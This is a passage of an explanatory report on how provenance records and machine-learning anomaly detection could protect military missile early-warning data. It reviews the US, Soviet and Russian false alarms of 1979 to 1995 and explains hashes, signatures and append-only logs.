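# Protecting military early-warning data with provenance records and machine-learning anomaly detection

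## What is early-warning data, and where can it become false?

A military early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that alerts a government to a missile or air attack while it still has time to act. The United States and Canada finished one of the first in 1957, a line of radars around the Arctic Circle built to detect Soviet bombers. The US Air Force added radars to detect ballistic missiles by 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). Early-warning data consists of the system's sensor readings and the messages that computers and officers derive from them, which commanders use to judge whether an attack is under way. A leader could order a nuclear launch that nobody can recall after believing a false warning, or lose the chance to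 respond after disbelieving a true one.

Two technical defences are meant to keep this data trustworthy. Provenance records document where data came from and what happened to it. Anomaly detection flags data that looks wrong, and increasingly relies on machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples. How much either defence can guarantee depends on where false data enters the chain, so assessing them requires understanding the chain.

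### One missile through the American chain

The American system is the best documented. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two US senators after a run of false alerts, describes three segments: sensors, then computers and communication links, then command posts. That description still fits. The most detailed public account of the timing is *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command. It follows a Russian intercontinental missile from launch to impact. The times below are Blair's reconstruction, not an official schedule, and the right-hand column is inferred from that reconstruction.

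| Minutes after launch | What happens | Sensor evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the hot exhaust plume and sends the data to warning teams | Infrared |
| 4 | Warning teams report their first level of confidence: none, medium or high | Infrared |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers | Infrared |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Infrared |
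| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missile in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets | Infrared and radar |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Infrared, then radar |
| 27–30 | The first warheads detonate | |

The satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust plume. The current ones belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS; the Space Force has retired the last two of their 1970s-era predecessors (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The physicist Theodore Postol told Resilience Media that SBIRS can see a launch within a few seconds of ignition, even through cloud, and locate it to within about a kilometre. The plume also carries some information about the missile. Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* explains that different fuels and engine designs produce exhaust of different composition and temperature,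 which gives missiles "signatures" that can help identify them. But the plume is bright only while the engine burns, which is four to seven minutes.

Raw infrared readings then go to ground stations, chiefly at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where software turns them into reports of events. The best public guide to this stage is a redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which Hayes (2026) examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Later procedures may have replaced it. The instruction divides warning into three jobs. Detection separates events from background noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination sorts events that threaten the United States or its interests from those that don't, using features such as location and direction of travel. Notification sends the result to command centres. Strategic Command concedes there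 that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

Early-warning radars confirm the satellite detections. Cortino and Murphy list radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. These track the missile as a solid object after its engine has burned out, but they cannot detect it until it climbs above their horizon. In a step called sensor fusion, computers then combine the satellite detections and radar tracks into a single estimate of what is flying, where it came from and where it will land.

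Officers judge that estimate. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, assesses attacks on North America, and Strategic Command takes over if the responsible command cannot. The assessment moves through a series of conference calls, each involving more senior people. In 1980 the first was the missile display conference, among duty officers. Next came the threat assessment conference, which could bring in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and then the missile attack conference, which brought in the president. The process that the independent scholar Stephen Schwartz described in Michigan Public's *Here's what experts say 'A House of Dynamite' gets wrong (and right)* (2025) still includes the last two conferences.

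Most early-warning work concerns events that are not attacks. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 that evaluated possible threats to North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 reached a threat assessment conference, and by October 1980 nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Hayes notes that no equivalent figures are public today.

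Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair's timetable allows up to seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review options and decide, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best. All three estimates assume a missile flight of about half an hour. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive sooner, and Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles would probably escape detection. Any check on the data has to finish within the time available or run before the launch.

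### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

The chain has had a safeguard against false data since long before machine learning. Called dual phenomenology, it requires two sensor types that rely on different physics to agree before commanders believe an attack is real. Sunlight glinting off cloud might look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but a radar would have no solid object to track. Hart and Goldwater called this requirement a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the system.

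Two infrared satellites viewing one plume from different angles both depend on heat, so they do not satisfy the requirement. The 2011 instruction calls for such "stereo" coverage of areas of interest in regional warning because it helps locate and classify a missile.

The dual phenomenology rule may be less strict than its reputation suggests. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Yet in Blair's timetable, the president may already be on the phone at minute four, and radars detect nothing before minute ten. Both accounts can be true if "alert" means a confirmed attack and infrared evidence alone is enough to start the calls. If so, the rule guides what leaders should believe by about minute fifteen but does little to prevent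 a false picture from forming in the first ten minutes.

An infrared or radar system qualifies as "green" under the 2011 instruction when it covers at least 75 percent of a defined threat area, so up to a quarter of that area can be uncovered. Commanders have also knowingly accepted more false reports to get faster warning of missiles aimed at forces in a region, which have shorter flight times. Regional and strategic warning share satellites and ground equipment, so a fault in the shared parts can affect both.

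The rule also cannot guard against errors in a computer that processes data from both sensors. If that computer garbles its output, the officer can receive false data even when the satellite and the radar are both right. Hart and Goldwater describe a partial remedy. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four major command posts, so duty officers could compare it with NORAD's processed version. Data from the other sensors went only through NORAD.

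### Where machine learning enters

Early-warning software probably uses some machine learning already. In September 2025 the warning squadron at Buckley accepted new processing software from a programme called FORGE. Its developer, SciTec (2025), describes the software as having "AI/ML throughout the stack" and credits it with finding fainter threats sooner and tracking them longer. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, and Space Systems Command, which acquired the software, announced the acceptance without mentioning AI, so the claim rests on a contractor with an interest in advertising it. The claim is credible, but it doesn't establish whether the learned components only sharpen images or also select which tracks an officer sees.

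Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply five or six real events a month, but Hayes gives six to twenty missiles for a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two counts probably cover different things. The proposed software, still in development when the Space Force described it, examines dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones and discarded no real events.

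That would leave about 240 false alarms per real event, greatly reducing the demands on officers' attention. The perfect record on real events is harder to interpret. If the study's tracks had the same proportions as the monthly traffic, only about 83 of 100,000 would have been real, and zero misses in 83 trials is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of three or four percent. The study may have included many more real launches, but Sodders does not give the mix. He also does not mention any test against an adversary trying to make a missile look like noise. The Space Force planned to accept the software into operation by early 2025, but public sources do not confirm that it did.

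Other uses remain proposals. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and could check sensor readings for patterns that indicate a faulty instrument. Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that the system already compared infrared signatures with those of earlier Soviet missiles, so the new part would be using a learned model for the comparison. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI to be used for sensor fusion, though they infer this from official statements and contractors' documents. In September 2026, the Pentagon was seeking AI to identify space and missile threats, according to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*.

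These uses carry different risks. A tool that flags a suspect sensor gives an officer more information to consider. A tool that removes false tracks could remove a real one by mistake, and the officer might then have nothing on the screen to question.

### Four places where data can become false

False information can enter at the scene, at the sensor, in the links and processing computers, or in the training data. At each point, this can happen by accident or through malice.

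The scene is the part of the world that the sensor observes. A defender may see healthy equipment reporting accurate measurements and still be misled, because the sensor is measuring something that resembles a missile or warhead. A decoy flying beside a warhead reflects radar waves, and aircraft afterburners are hot. Hart and Goldwater mention natural phenomena, in the atmosphere and on the ground, that give infrared indications like a missile's.

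Data can be false from the start if the sensor's measurement is wrong. A detector can fail, or an adversary can attempt sensor spoofing, which means making a sensor, or the system reading it, report something that is not there. For example, a radar that receives an imitation of its own echo may report an object in empty sky. Later systems would then process that report correctly, and the only conflicting data might come from a second sensor that uses different physics.

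The links and processing computers that come next carry, convert, combine and display the readings, and each of these operations can change them. In June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD put the digit 2 where zeros belonged in messages counting incoming missiles, although no sensor had detected any. An attacker can also corrupt data deliberately through false data injection, which means altering measurements after a sensor takes them and before anyone uses them. A defender who could compare what left the sensor with what reached the screen would find a mismatch.

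Training data matters only in systems that use machine learning, but it can become false years before the launch it affects. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page describes software that learns from archived SBIRS tracks, both real and false, and is planned to reduce false tracks by 70 percent. If the archive labels some real launches as false, through error or data poisoning (altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves), the model may learn to discard launches of that kind. The live data from such a launch would then be sound, but the model would wrongly classify the launch as false.

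### What can be known about one radar track

Suppose the warning radar at Fylingdales, in northern England, detects an object rising over the horizon. After several echoes, its computer issues a track, which is a series of positions and speeds with a predicted point of impact. The track passes through a processing centre and appears on a screen in Colorado.

The track's provenance is the record of where it came from, who or what handled it, and how it changed. A good record would list the radar and time of each echo, the version of the software that joined the echoes into a track, and any officer who reclassified the object.

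The data has integrity if nobody and nothing has altered it since a stated moment, such as when it left the radar's computer. This can be checked with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, which changes if the data changes. If the fingerprint computed in Colorado matches a trustworthy copy of the one computed at Fylingdales, the track arrived intact. The check only detects changes made after the first hash was computed. If the radar's computer had garbled the track before then, the fingerprints would still match.

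Authenticity means that the track comes from the source it names, in this case Fylingdales and not a machine imitating it. The usual evidence is a digital signature, a value that the radar's computer makes with a secret key. Others can use the signature to check who signed the track and whether it has been altered.

Anomaly detection needs none of this. It compares the track with a model of what is normal and flags departures, such as an object that accelerates with no engine burning or one that appears in mid-flight when no satellite detected a launch. It may catch a forgery with a valid signature, but it may also flag a real attack, because real attacks are abnormal too.

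Data can be authentic and still lead to a false conclusion. The Fylingdales track could have a valid signature, a matching hash and a complete, correct provenance record, yet the object could be a spent rocket stage falling out of orbit rather than a warhead. Accurate data can also fail an authenticity check, as would happen if someone copied a correct track and sent it without signing it with the radar's key. Signatures and hashes concern the history of a message, so determining whether a missile is in the air takes other evidence, such as a second sensor.

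### What is secret, and what stands in for it

Outsiders know little about how the real system performs and cannot test either defence on it. The Pentagon withheld passages from the public version of the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment Ground-Based Radars* (2016) under rules that protect military plans and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. Censors also removed from the 2011 instruction the ten measures analysts use to grade regional warning and parts of the plan for what to do if both main processing sites are lost. No public document describes how the machine-learning components now in use were trained or how often they are wrong.

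This report therefore has to rely on other evidence, some of which applies to early warning better than the rest. Past false alarms come from actual warning systems, but mostly from old hardware and from accidents, in which no opponent chose the moment. Mathematical results hold wherever their assumptions do, though whether a warning system meets those assumptions is often secret as well. Laboratory attacks on other sensors and models can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how likely it is at Buckley or Fylingdales. Nuclear-test monitoring is perhaps the closest comparison, because it also requires rival governments to trust readings from remote, unattended instruments. However, its analysts can take hours or days to examine a suspicious signal.

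## What caused past false alarms, and would either defence have stopped them?

The best evidence of how a warning system produces false alarms comes from the United States between October 1979 and June 1980. The four American alarms that reached threat assessment conferences all occurred in those eight months, and many of the memoranda officials wrote about them are now public. A Soviet alarm in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995 are just as famous but less well documented. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found almost no documentary evidence on Soviet incidents, so historians depend mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

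In November 1979 and June 1980, computers showed missiles that no sensor had detected. In the other four cases, the sensors detected something real, and software or people took it for a possible attack. Provenance records could have helped with the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but only if the records began at the right point in the data chain, and they could have done very little about the other four.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

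Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile strike. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation moved into the regular warning display. It calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. Nobody established how the simulation reached the display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that testers could not reproduce the failure, and that human error, computer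 error or both might have caused it.

Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) is a White House covering note to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that NORAD's display conflicted with their direct sensor feeds. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown wrote that reaching a firm judgement took under six minutes; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

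Marking test data in its provenance record would have stopped this alarm only if the test software had marked every simulated message when it created the message, and the live system had refused any message with that mark. Without the refusal, operators could have missed the mark on a crowded screen. It would be safer for the live system to reject any report that it cannot trace to a real sensor's signature, because that would work even if the testers forgot to mark their messages. Signing messages only as they left NORAD would have made the false alarm more convincing, because SAC would have received cryptographic proof that the simulated attack data came from NORAD.

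Two smaller incidents the following March show how labels could fail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes a test on 5 March at a new radar site that was not yet operational. The radar's computer mistook a simulated target for a real one, and the false report went to NORAD. A "simulated" mark on the input would have helped only if the software had copied it to the output. The next day, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and a satellite ground station transmitted test data as real. If that switch had also controlled a digital label, the label would have been authentic but would have wrongly marked the test data as real.

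Brown had told Carter in November that this could not happen again, because nobody could connect the test computer to the main system any longer without warning everyone concerned. Test data still entered the live system during a test on 6 March. The rule may have limited the harm, since everyone involved in the test had received 72 hours' notice and recognised the error at once.

An anomaly detector that examined only the messages would probably have done badly in November 1979. The simulation was designed to resemble a Soviet attack, so a model of what attacks look like would have classified it as one. A model of normal messages would have flagged it as unusual, but would flag a real attack too. A detector that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor feeds could have caught the mismatch, as officers did by eye in about a minute.

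NORAD eventually built a separate test centre, with a working equivalent of the computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, so that testers no longer needed the live system. This remedy used neither provenance records nor anomaly detection. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the cost at $16 million and concluded that this type of alarm should not recur. The National Security Archive notes that NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but was refused the money.

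### June 1980: how a signature could certify an error

The June alarms were caused by a faulty chip in the multiplexer, a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip turned zeros into 2s at random.

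Secretary of Defense Brown's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display also began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's officers were sending out this warning but could not see it, because their own screen received its data by another route.

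If NORAD had signed its outgoing messages, the signatures would not have exposed the false missile count. The main computer would have passed on a count of 000, and the faulty chip would have changed it to 200 as the multiplexer turned it into a message. The transmitter would have signed the message only after that change. SAC's computer would then have correctly confirmed that the message came from NORAD and that nobody had altered it since it was signed.

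Signing the data before it reached the multiplexer would have helped, but the multiplexer changed the data's format, so the signature would not have matched even a correctly prepared message. SAC would have needed the signed original alongside the formatted version, and a way to check that they meant the same thing.

NORAD made a similar comparison at its own end of the line, adding programs that traced each message through preparation and checked that the transmission matched the input. This would catch a chip that turned 000 into 200. It would not have caught the simulated attack in November, because the outgoing messages may well have matched the false input.

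Hart and Goldwater list several other changes. NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. It also gave the line-test message a new format with no missile counts, so that a stray digit could no longer make a test look like an attack. Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, an error-detecting code that the sender computes from a message and the recipient recomputes. Like a signature, it misses errors that occur before the sender computes it. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, they now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first.

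The June 1980 false alarm is the strongest case for anomaly detection. Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Software could have run the same three checks in seconds.

Yet NORAD's own automatic check failed. After 3 June, engineers installed a "software trap" to recognise a repeat of the error (Budura, 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*). On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in its earlier configuration to reproduce the fault. The 2s came back, the trap did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown did not explain why the trap failed. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

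Comparing data from two systems can also wrongly indicate faults. Bowsher (1985), then head of GAO, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD's computers and those of the other command posts processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. An automatic comparison would have flagged some of them as faults even though both computers were working as designed. Bowsher also testified that false events "have not stopped".

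Provenance records might have been most useful for investigating the alarms afterwards. Brown told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again under test, and Hartinger's investigators could not reproduce the November failure either. A record of each message before and after every processing step would have shown where the false data first appeared, even if it had come too late to prevent the alert to bomber crews.

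### Real objects and wrong conclusions

On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) recalled hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The duty officer decided against a more urgent conference because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

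The radar was working, and NORAD was right to trust it. A provenance record would have reassured NORAD in the same way, and might have made the false conclusion more convincing.

An anomaly detector would have had a better chance if it could compare the track with NORAD's catalogue of objects in orbit. Similar confusion had arisen a few weeks earlier, when another radar reported a decaying space object with high confidence. But GAO found that inadequate computers forced NORAD to use less accurate methods to track most of its 4,000-odd objects, which could have made a match harder.

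GAO's report inconsistently attributes the October alert to the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon on one page and the alert of 15 March 1980 to the same radar on the next. The October date is correct. Hart and Goldwater give it, as does the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

The March alert concerned real missiles, which Soviet forces fired from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Hart and Goldwater count four, while Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, mentions two tracks. Early in a flight, computers can predict only a range of possible impact points, called a threat fan, and one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles' impact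 points were in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought convening it had been prudent. An anomaly detector would probably have flagged the event too, because the fan was unusual even though launches from that site were routine. The flag would have been correct, and it would have given the officers another reason to worry.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from satellites designed to avoid such mistakes. Forden explains that they watched the edge of the Earth at a glancing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor, and the system reported several launches. Podvig writes that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, checked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported that to the higher command centre. Ground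 radars had found nothing either, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. How close this came to war is disputed. Podvig writes that, under Soviet procedure, leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch.

The readings did come from the satellite, so a signature would have confirmed their origin. Software had already examined them and classified them as missiles. An anomaly detector trained on the same satellites' history might have made the same mistake, because the system had been operational only since the previous year and Forden thinks this alignment may have been the first it encountered. Engineers later rewrote the program to filter out such reflections. The Soviet Union also apparently put satellites in a different orbit so that at least one would have a view free of glare.

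Petrov reasoned a little like an anomaly detector. He later said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and five did not fit the massive strike his superiors had told him to expect. This reasoning worked because the error was small. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches, they would have matched the expected attack. The same reasoning would also have made a real attack with five missiles look like a mistake.

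On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its path looked to Russian radar crews like that of an American Trident missile that might explode high in the atmosphere to blind their radars. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects the president with military advisers. Forden infers that the device's display must have shown no wider attack, because Russian satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches.

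The radar data had no known fault, so a record of its history would not have helped the crews identify the rocket. Forden mentions that a launch notification had been sent beforehand, so it seems that either it did not reach the radar crews or they did not connect it with what they saw. A system that attached verified launch notices to matching tracks might have prevented the alarm. An anomaly detector would very likely have flagged the flight as unusual, which the crews already knew.

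The table compares the six cases. Its two middle columns are judgements about what would have happened, because nobody has tested either defence on the original data.

| Alarm and cause | Where it went wrong | Provenance record | Anomaly detector | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979: falling rocket body | Interpretation of a radar track | Would have confirmed a genuine track | Might have matched it to a catalogued object | No second radar confirmed it; impact time was passing |
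| November 1979: simulated attack | Processing computers | Effective if test data was marked at origin and the live system refused it | Effective only if it compared the display with sensor feeds | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| March 1980: Soviet training launch | Early prediction of impact | Would have confirmed genuine tracks | Would probably have added to the alarm | Predicted impacts moved to Kamchatka |
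| June 1980: faulty chip | Preparation of messages | Useless if signed after the fault; effective if checked against the input | Good chance of catching erratic counts | Sensors showed nothing; command posts saw different numbers |
| September 1983: sunlight on clouds | Software's reading of a real scene | Would have confirmed genuine readings | Effective only if it allowed for the sun's position | No visual or radar confirmation; only five missiles |
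| January 1995: research rocket | Interpretation of a radar track | Would have helped only if linked to the launch notice | Would probably have added to the alarm | Satellites showed no wider attack |

### From accidents to deliberate attacks

In most of these cases, officers recognised the error because they had a source of information that the fault had not affected. In November 1979 this was the direct line from the sensors. An accidental fault affects such sources only if they share a component with whatever failed, but an attacker who knew about them would try to corrupt them as well, or wait until one was out of service.

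The accidents show where false data can enter. A broken chip in a multiplexer could put 200 missiles on SAC's screen, and an intruder who controlled that multiplexer could do the same without touching any sensors. The accidents provide little evidence of how hard it would be to gain that control, then or now.

These false alarms also make false data look easier to recognise than it might be. The June numbers were random and differed from one command post to another. An intruder could have sent every post the same plausible raid, as the November simulation did by accident. Officers still noticed the conflict in November within a minute, which is the strongest evidence in these cases for keeping direct sensor feeds. But there was no crisis that morning, and an attacker could wait for a worse moment. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued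 that the same alarms could have been far more dangerous during a confrontation with Moscow or alongside a Soviet missile test.

The known cases are also a poor guide to how often false alarms happened, because they are the ones that frightened senior people. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment produced a false message perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of these messages before June 1980.

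None of the six alarms involved a real attack, so they provide no evidence about whether either defence would let a real warning through. An attacker might want to cause false alarms so that a real warning is dismissed. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts on 3 June, even after everyone had agreed that the data was false. They asked, but did not answer, whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data.

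## What does a signed provenance record prove?

Signing only NORAD's outgoing messages would not have exposed the faulty chip of June 1980. A better record would carry a signature from every computer that handled the data, and nobody could change it later without detection. Engineers can build such a record with the standard cryptography that already protects web traffic and some news photographs. No public document establishes whether any early-warning system works this way, so the Fylingdales radar track can only illustrate how one might.

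### From fingerprint to log

Every record starts with a hash, a value that a standard procedure called a hash function computes from the data. SHA-384 is one of two hash functions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lists for national security systems, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. It produces 48 bytes whether the input is one radar track or a year of them. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-384 value, so matching hashes are strong evidence of matching data. But an intruder who alters a track can also compute its new hash, and a recipient who gets both from the intruder will find that they match.

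A digital signature prevents this by adding a secret. The radar's computer holds a private key, which never leaves it, and anyone may have the matching public key. In outline, the computer hashes the track *m* and uses the private key to calculate a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)). The recipient then runs Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns "valid" only if someone used the matching private key on exactly that track. The recipient also needs to know that the public key belongs to Fylingdales. The usual evidence is a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority signs a statement of who holds which key.

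The radar can include the time in the signed message, but if its clock is wrong, the signed time will be wrong too. As a check, a separate timestamp authority can receive the hash, add the time from its own clock and sign the two together. This proves that the track existed by that time, though it could be much older.

When data passes through several processing steps, each computer signs a record containing the hash of its input, the hash of its output, the software version and the hash of the previous record. Altering an early record would break its link to the next one. Someone who controls the store of records could still delete the newest ones, or substitute a different chain if the signers cooperated.

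An append-only log makes such changes detectable with a hash tree. The log's operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. Suppose the log has eight entries and the Fylingdales track is the third. To prove that the track is there, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. A verifier hashes the track and works upwards:

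- H(h₃, h₄) = h₃₄
- H(h₁₂, h₃₄) = h₁₋₄
- H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈) = root

If the result equals the root that the operator signed earlier, the track is in the log. The proof grows slowly with the log, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover. For a log of one month's 6,500 potential missile events, the proof would need 13 hashes, or 624 bytes. A similar proof shows that a newer log still contains every entry in an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

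A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people, who would discover this only by comparing roots. In *AI Data Security*, NSA (2025) and partner agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger of changes to AI data, saying it helps ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". That holds only if people outside the operator's control keep copies of the roots. In an early-warning system, each command post could keep its own copies.

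### One track, from echo to screen

Suppose the radar at Fylingdales detects a rising object. A filter keeps the track, fusion software combines it with a satellite detection, and the result appears on a screen in Colorado.

| Step | What the computer signs | What a verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | The track, the time of each echo, a sequence number and the software version | The key belongs to Fylingdales, the number follows the previous one and the time is recent |
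| Filter | The hash of the radar's track, the decision to keep it and the output | The hash matches the track that the radar signed |
| Fusion | The hashes of the filtered track and the satellite detection, and the combined estimate | Both inputs have valid records of their own |
| Display | The hashes of the estimate and of the message sent to the screen | The hashes match the estimate and the message, and the log contains every earlier record |

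If every check succeeds, the verifier can tell which computer's key signed each version of the track. The checks do not prove that the computers worked correctly. The fusion software might combine a radar track of one object with a satellite detection of another, and its signature on the result would still be valid. To catch the mistake, a second computer must repeat the calculation from the same inputs and compare the results. The signed record identifies the inputs and the software version, but the second computer needs copies of both, and the software must give the same output each time it runs on the same inputs.

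The filter is harder to check because a track that reaches the screen carries its own history but no information about the tracks that the filter discarded. If the filter discards the track of a real missile, every signature on the remaining tracks is still valid. To expose the loss, the filter would have to sign and log each track it discards, and another computer would have to confirm that the tracks kept and discarded add up to the tracks received. Because false alarms far outnumber real events, nearly all the logged tracks would be false alarms, and somebody would still have to examine them to find a real missile.

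### Two standards for recording history

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV in 2013. PROV divides history into entities, activities and agents. Entities are things with a history, such as the Fylingdales track. Activities are processes that use or produce entities, such as one run of the fusion software. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. In a PROV record of the example, the fusion run *used* the radar track and the satellite detection, *generated* the combined estimate, and was *associated with* a particular version of the software and the officer in charge.

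An investigator can follow these links backward from a false estimate to everything that contributed to it, or forward from a faulty software version to every estimate it produced. PROV does not itself supply signatures, however, and anyone can write a false history in correct PROV.

The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) combines a history with signatures for photographs, video, audio and documents. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that software collects assertions, which are statements about where a file came from and what someone did to it, then gathers them into a claim and signs the claim. The resulting package is called a manifest. C2PA (2025) requires every manifest to contain a list of actions and a "hard binding", usually a hash, that ties the manifest to the file. When someone makes a new file from older ones, the manifest lists the older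 files as ingredients. A manifest for the combined estimate could list the radar track and the satellite detection in the same way.

The C2PA specification doesn't allow anyone to modify an assertion after signing, but a later signer can delete certain assertions if the manifest records the deletion. Nobody may delete the list of actions or the hard binding. Recorded deletions might be useful to allies who share warning data, because one government could withhold details of a radar's performance without hiding the omission.

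C2PA's software reports whether a manifest is well-formed, valid and trusted. "Trusted" means that the signer's certificate traces back to an authority on an approved list. C2PA says its standard does not establish whether the recorded history is true. The mechanism would carry over to radar data fairly easily, but early-warning operators could not set aside doubtful data until the next day, as a newspaper can with a doubtful photograph.

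### The exact guarantee

A signed provenance record proves that the named keys were used to sign exactly these data and that the log received the entries in this order, but only under several conditions. The signers must have kept their private keys secret. The hash and signature algorithms must resist forgery, and the software must implement them correctly. The verifier must have the right public keys, and the log's operator must have shown everyone the same log.

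A valid signature shows which key signed a record, but not who used the key. Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification made a similar distinction when it narrowed the term "actor" to exclude humans and organisations. A valid signature from Fylingdales's key is evidence about the people at Fylingdales only if they alone could use the key. The log likewise shows only the order in which records entered it. A satellite report delayed by a slow link could enter the log after a radar track that began later, so investigators would need the sensors' own timestamps, with whatever errors their clocks had, to work out which came first.

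A signed provenance record does not prove that the data is true. If sunlight caused a satellite to produce false readings, as happened in September 1983, the satellite would still sign them. Sensors can also sign measurements that an adversary has falsified. The record may also be incomplete, because a complete history of one track is not evidence that there were no others.

A valid signature does not prove that data is current. An adversary who recorded a genuine Fylingdales track last month could send it again today, and its signature would still be valid because the radar did sign it. The receiving computer can catch the repetition by rejecting records with sequence numbers it has already received or timestamps that are too old. A five-second limit would block most recordings, but it would also block a new report that took six seconds to arrive over a damaged link.

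Even true, complete and current data can mislead someone, as the track of the falling rocket body did in October 1979.

### When someone else can use the key

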